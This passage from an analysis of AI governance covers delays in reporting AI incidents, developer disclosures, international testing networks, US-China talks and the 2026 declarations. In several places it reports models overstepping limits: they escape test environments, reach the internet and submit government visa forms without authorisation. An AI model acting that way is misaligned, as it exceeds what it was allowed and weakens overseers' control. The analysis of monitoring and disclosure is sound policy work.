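Delays also distort trends. Suppose the total number of incidents doubles every four months, and outsiders learn of each incident three months after it happens. They will always know of only about 60% of the incidents so far. If incidents instead occurred at a steady rate of two a month, outsiders would always be missing six, a shrinking share of the total. The same delay is therefore more misleading in a fast takeoff, when an up-to-date count would be most useful.

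A late discovery can also change an assessment that others have already read. Anthropic found that it had run 133 million conversations with contractors without its biological-weapons filters. Its February risk report had not considered the platforms that hosted these conversations. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but it revised its February estimate from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic added that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems remained undetected.

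A government should draw a similar inference about other developers. After July, a lack of reported escapes from a company's test environments was weak evidence that none had happened, unless the company could show that it had looked for them. Anthropic had reported none for three months, although several had already occurred. OpenAI's disclosure improved what could be known about escapes at other companies too, because a rival learned from it what to search for.

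### The developers' reasons

Anthropic says the July delay happened mainly because it didn't know the test machines could reach the internet. The company and Irregular had misunderstood each other about this, and neither was watching the logs closely enough to notice. Anthropic acknowledged that real-time monitoring or a more careful reading of the transcripts could have exposed the problem sooner.

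Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) withholds the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly because naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. That risk is a good reason to keep the names from the public, but not to withhold the information from the organisation itself, which needs it to fix the weakness.

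Anthropic also judged that the October cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than those it had reported in July and September. The State Department official's account supports this for the visa forms. But although an unprocessed form harms nobody, a four-month delay in noticing that a model submitted one is direct evidence about whether its developer would notice something worse. A developer that ranks incidents only by the damage they did will be slow to report some of the most informative ones.

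In July Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review in which METR would see all the relevant transcripts and the public would see only one transcript, lightly redacted. In September it said it was setting clear criteria for what it reports about its models' behaviour and when. If it published those criteria in advance, outsiders could tell whether a report was late or the company had never considered it due.

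Reporting can also hurt the company that reports. Anthropic searched its records, found the incidents and informed the government, and the Super Intelligence Force responded by publicly describing them as "fraudulent use" of government systems. A competitor with the same problem that had not searched would have attracted no attention. Penalties for late reports would make this worse if they applied only after discovery, because companies would be safer if they looked less carefully. A duty to monitor tests and internal use, with outside checks on whether the monitoring works, would avoid rewarding companies for not looking. The reporting deadlines in the American state laws don't impose such a duty.

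## What governments tell one another

Governments are fairly open with one another about their methods for testing AI. They share much less about what unreleased models can do and, in public at least, almost nothing about their own expectations or plans. Ten members run a network of institutes that test models together, and in November 2026 nine governments and nine companies signed a French declaration in favour of faster warnings. The United States and China agreed in September to tell each other about serious AI incidents, but the channel for doing so was not yet operating seven weeks later.

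### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the United Kingdom as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

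NAAIMES dropped the word "safety" from its name and now describes its work as strengthening the science of evaluation, which businesses and governments need when they decide how to adopt AI (NAAIMES, 2026). Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to test it, which probably makes the narrower purpose easier to sustain. But members can also work together for years without comparing their estimates of the danger.

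In the first joint test, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released, through the same three benchmarks. These covered school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. The teams met weekly and recorded their choices about prompts, randomness and maximum answer length, so that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes could discuss how differences in method affected the results.

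Such choices can greatly affect results. Suppose a model would answer 95% of the questions correctly, but one institute's length limit cuts off a tenth of the model's answers. That institute would record 85.5%, and another with a higher limit would record 95%. Their governments could then disagree about the model's ability only because the institutes used different settings. METR's rules for scoring cheating had a far larger effect, changing one model's time horizon from 11 hours to more than 270.

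Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented the results in Paris in February 2025 as *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists participants from nine of the network's ten members, all except the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

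The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because their results also depend on their tools and how long they may keep trying.

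This work is useful because a joint risk assessment needs comparable measurements. But when the members tested a model like Llama, which anyone could download, they learned nothing about what developers were still keeping private.

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, making settings and scoring comparable, and drawing out a model's full ability, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute separately argued that evaluators should publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous datasets and techniques for getting round safeguards. France's institute advised evaluators who are short of time to ask first which results would change a decision. Two governments that disagree about the danger could ask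 each other that question before choosing a test, much as the worried and sceptical forecasters did in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project.

### What the British and American institutes could share

When the network first met, its members promised to share research, test results and tools "as appropriate", which left each of them to decide what was appropriate. In March 2025 Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed a way to decide. AISI stands for AI safety institute, the name that both organisations then used. (The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is CAISI.)

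Thurnherr gives three reasons for the two institutes to share information. If institutes agree on methods, developers face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. Openness also makes other governments more willing to cooperate later, and it lets more institutes work on the same problems without duplicating effort.

The main risks are that a leak helps a rival state or a criminal, and that developers stop trusting an institute with their secrets and withhold information that no law requires them to provide. Thurnherr also warns that institutes that share everything could all adopt the same mistaken method.

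Under the proposal, the institute decides whether to share each kind of information by asking whether it could include a company's secrets and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If both answers are no, the institute shares the information with everyone. If either is yes, it keeps the information from the network. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, the information falls in a grey area.

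| Tier | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Share with the whole network by default | Lessons on running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Grey area, decided case by case | Early research, detailed test methods, test results once a model is public, risk estimates and capability forecasts |
| Keep from the network, but perhaps share with a trusted ally | Reports of cyber incidents at developers, test results and access before release, model weights and other company secrets |

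Under this scheme, governments would readily agree on what counts as an incident but might not tell one another about incidents at their own developers. Test methods also fall into different tiers. A standard for which models to test is safe to share, while a full procedure for drawing out a model's knowledge of weapons could help someone obtain that knowledge.

Risk estimates and forecasts fall in the grey area. Sharing them could improve other countries' foresight and bring their views closer together, but a malicious actor who learned that an institute expects a model to be very good at some form of attack would have a reason to steal that model.

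Estimates can also reveal the evidence behind them. Suppose two institutes both put the chance of a dangerous capability within a year at 20%. One then tests an unreleased model and announces 60%. Its odds have risen from 1:4 to 3:2, so the other institute can infer that it saw evidence six times as likely if the capability is coming within the year as if it is not. Only a few developers submit unreleased models, so the other institute could probably guess whose model it was. That developer might reasonably feel that the testing institute had disclosed the result.

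Institutes could compare forecasts without revealing what developers have told them in confidence if each kept two, one based only on published evidence and one that also uses the confidential information. They could exchange the first kind freely. If those matched, any difference between their full forecasts would come from private information. If they didn't, the institutes would know that they also read the public evidence differently.

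The proposal is written from the position of the two institutes that have information to share. Thurnherr recognises that this position could change, and it has become less secure. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and the Trump administration reportedly asked developers to stop giving new models to Britain's institute before release, then withdrew the request. Even America's closest ally can therefore lose access to restricted models if Washington decides so.

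Other members see even less. The European Commission has legal powers over models intended for its market, but most members of the network have no leading developer at home and no comparable access. They can either accept or discount an American or British assessment. If they all accept it, ten governments may appear to agree about a danger that only one or two have been able to examine.

### The International AI Safety Report

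The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing governments have to a joint risk assessment, though they don't write it themselves. They commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. The first full edition, in January 2025, had 96 contributing experts, and the second, in February 2026, had more than 100.

A writing group drafts the report and gets comments from a panel of experts nominated by about 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD. Bengio and the writers decide the final content. Britain provides the secretariat. The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments have less to disagree about.

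When contributors disagree, the report describes the range of views. For example, the first edition said that some experts thought people were likely to lose control of AI, some thought it implausible, and others thought the likelihood modest but the harm severe enough to deserve attention. This summary is fair to each view, but it gives no probabilities and doesn't say how many experts held each one. Ministers can therefore quote it accurately to support either acting or waiting.

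The report summarises research that readers can look up. It can use an institute's published test results, but results that a government holds in confidence would be of little use because readers couldn't check them. This means the writers can't draw on new results until they are disclosed. They stopped collecting evidence for the first edition on 5 December 2024, and 15 days later OpenAI announced test scores for its o3 model that were far above those of earlier systems. Bengio had to add a note saying that AI had gained capabilities since the report was written. Since October 2025 the project has also issued shorter updates between editions. These reduce the delay between a result's publication and its assessment, but not the months before publication when only the developer knows about it.

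### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese leaders first discussed the dangers of AI in 2023, in Woodside, California, and their officials met in Switzerland the following year. The American delegation wanted to talk about runaway AI. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports, citing four people who were there, that the Chinese side dismissed this as academic and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap".

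The suspicion is understandable, because an American official who sincerely fears AI would issue the same warning as one who only wants to hold China back, and the export controls made the second motive easy to believe. The two countries did agree in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which didn't require them to settle whether AI might escape human control.

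The talks then lapsed until 2026, when the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments, according to the Los Angeles Times. If so, seeing what one model could do did more to bring them together than two years of arguments had. They may still have had different fears, such as an accident for the United States and an American cyberweapon for China.

After a summit in late September 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments each published an account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes both. The accounts agree on the substance, describing a dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be "by November", while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and said "in November".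 According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text didn't use it. The discrepancy is harmless, but the two governments' accounts of an accident could differ in the same way.

By 11 November Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, had said that the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which relays reporting by Reuters, said on 16 November that the incident channel was not yet operational and that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

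Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three accounts of the result have appeared:

- Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.
- Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the statement, which is broader than Bessent's and commits China to less.
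- Trump announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has said what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them.

Even Bessent's version leaves a lot open. An officer who spends five seconds approving an AI system's list of targets counts as involved, and neither government could see from outside whether the other's officers do more than that.

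### When each side would have to report

The channel also needs a threshold, and experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different ones. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

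If the incidents of 2026 had happened in China, Triolo's trigger would have covered several of them, including the one at Australia's Medicare portal. Most would have gone unreported under Chan's trigger because they did little damage. With Triolo's lower threshold, each government would learn more about how well the other's developers control their systems, but the governments would also exchange many more reports, each embarrassing to the sender.

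Triolo points out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. The American task force considering such a requirement won't make its recommendations until February 2027. Until then, the governments can use a hotline to share only what companies have noticed and chosen to tell them. If the visa form that an Anthropic model submitted in May 2026 had been on a Chinese government website, Washington would not have warned Beijing for more than four months, even with an instant connection.

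### What the two could credibly reveal

A government learns most from another's warning when it comes early. Suppose an AI agent has disrupted a Chinese hospital, and Beijing thinks an accident and a deliberate American attack are equally likely. Washington then says it was an accident. If Washington would always say this after an accident and 80% of the time after an attack, Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack should fall only from 50% to 44%.

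Now suppose Washington had warned Beijing before anyone at the hospital noticed a problem. If Washington manages to give such a warning in half of all accidents, but would give one in only 5% of attacks because it would spoil them, the chance that this was an attack falls to 9%. Better monitoring by developers would therefore make a government's explanations more believable as well as faster.

Capabilities are harder to prove. Each country can test the other's released models, and many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so American testers can run them without permission. For an unreleased American model, Beijing would have to trust the test scores Washington reported or inspect the model, which Washington is unlikely to allow. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that China is behind but close enough to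 believe it can catch up, VOA reports. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, revealing the gap is most likely to make rivals less careful in this situation, provided a small lead is enough to win.

A government's actions are better evidence of its intentions than its statements. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so Beijing can be fairly confident that the United States means to stay ahead. Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips that America allows them to buy. Bessent took this as a sign that China is building its own supply, though it could also mean that buyers expect Washington to change the rules again.

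A promise to slow down would be harder to make credible. Outsiders can see chip purchases and new data centres, but they can't easily tell whether a data centre is training a more capable model or serving customers. McGuire suggested September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He still thought dialogue could help each government understand the risks, which requires much less trust than a joint slowdown.

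### Two declarations in November 2026

President Macron of France gathered leaders and company heads on 9 November for talks that ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Nichols (2026) counted six governments and ten companies, and noted that the declaration remained open to others. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the American Treasury Secretary was at the meeting.

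The declaration's firmest promises concern evaluation. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their tests in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to be able to shut a model down even during training or internal use. The declaration sets no deadline for disclosure, so a company could comply by disclosing a capability on the day it releases the model.

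The declaration's wording is weaker on warnings. The signatories commit to sharing information in general, but they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents, and they will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration goes further than American and European incident rules in one respect, because it also mentions "material precursor signals of serious harm". The phrase could cover an alarming test result before anything has gone wrong, but it doesn't cover training plans or forecasts.

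*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks means of enforcement. The complaint is fair, because the text contains no penalties. The declaration can still be useful if the repository collects comparable results, since experts in other countries could use them whether or not their own governments had signed.

Six days later the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. It aims to protect the supply chains behind AI. According to VOA, the signatories will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, which includes software and knowledge as well as goods. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*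 (News, 2026) adds that the signatories will set up working groups and that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

Britain and Japan signed both the Paris Call and the San Francisco Declaration, which may conflict. For example, a detailed method for testing whether a model can attack a power grid is useful safety information under the Paris Call, but could also count as sensitive knowledge under the San Francisco Declaration. China's foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings". Four days before the two presidents met, the declaration would not have reassured a Chinese official who already thought American safety proposals were a trap.

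### When Britain lost American nuclear information

Britain's nuclear partnership with the United States in the 1940s shows how an ally may respond when it stops receiving information. Britain was ahead at first, and in 1941 its scientists concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible and passed their findings to the Americans. The American programme soon overtook Britain's, and in January 1943 officials in Washington sharply restricted what the British could learn. Britain considered building a bomb alone but could hardly spare the resources in wartime, so it bargained for renewed access.

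Churchill and Roosevelt restored the exchange in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Scientists working on the same part of the project would share their results in full, with separate arrangements for the large production plants. The agreement also covered intentions, since neither country could use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain consented to its use against Japan in July 1945. British scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory learned a great deal about designing a bomb, but Britain learned much less about producing plutonium.

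Roosevelt and Churchill agreed privately in 1944 that their countries should continue to collaborate on atomic energy after the war. Congress didn't know about this agreement when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended the exchange of information on nuclear weapons with all foreign countries, including Britain.

In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. The Act was one of their reasons, but they also wanted influence and were unsure that America would always defend them. They had approved a reactor for making plutonium in December 1945, before Congress passed it. Losing American information made the work slower and more expensive but did not prevent it. In 1948 Britain also gave up its right to consent to America's use of the bomb, in return for an exchange of information on a limited list of topics. Close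 cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik.

An ally that loses access to American models might invest in its own testers or its own developer, partly to have something to trade. Britain's experience also shows the risk of relying on informal arrangements, because the British institute's early access to models depends on voluntary agreements and another government's goodwill. A legislature or a new administration could end that access without intending to break a promise.

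The comparison fails in several ways. The nuclear exchange mostly covered how to build a weapon, while AI institutes mostly exchange ways to measure danger, which are easier to share safely. Governments owned the wartime secrets, but private companies own today's models and can sell access to an ally whose government has been shut out. Outsiders can also detect a nuclear test, and an American aircraft picked up traces of the first Soviet one within days in 1949. But a company can finish training a far more capable model without leaving any comparable sign.

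The biggest difference between AI and nuclear weapons here may be the timescale. Britain took almost six years to build a bomb after deciding to, even with people who had worked at Los Alamos. If AI takeoff lasted 18 months, an ally that lost access at the start would have no time to build a substitute, and would have to judge the danger from old information and whatever others chose to tell it.
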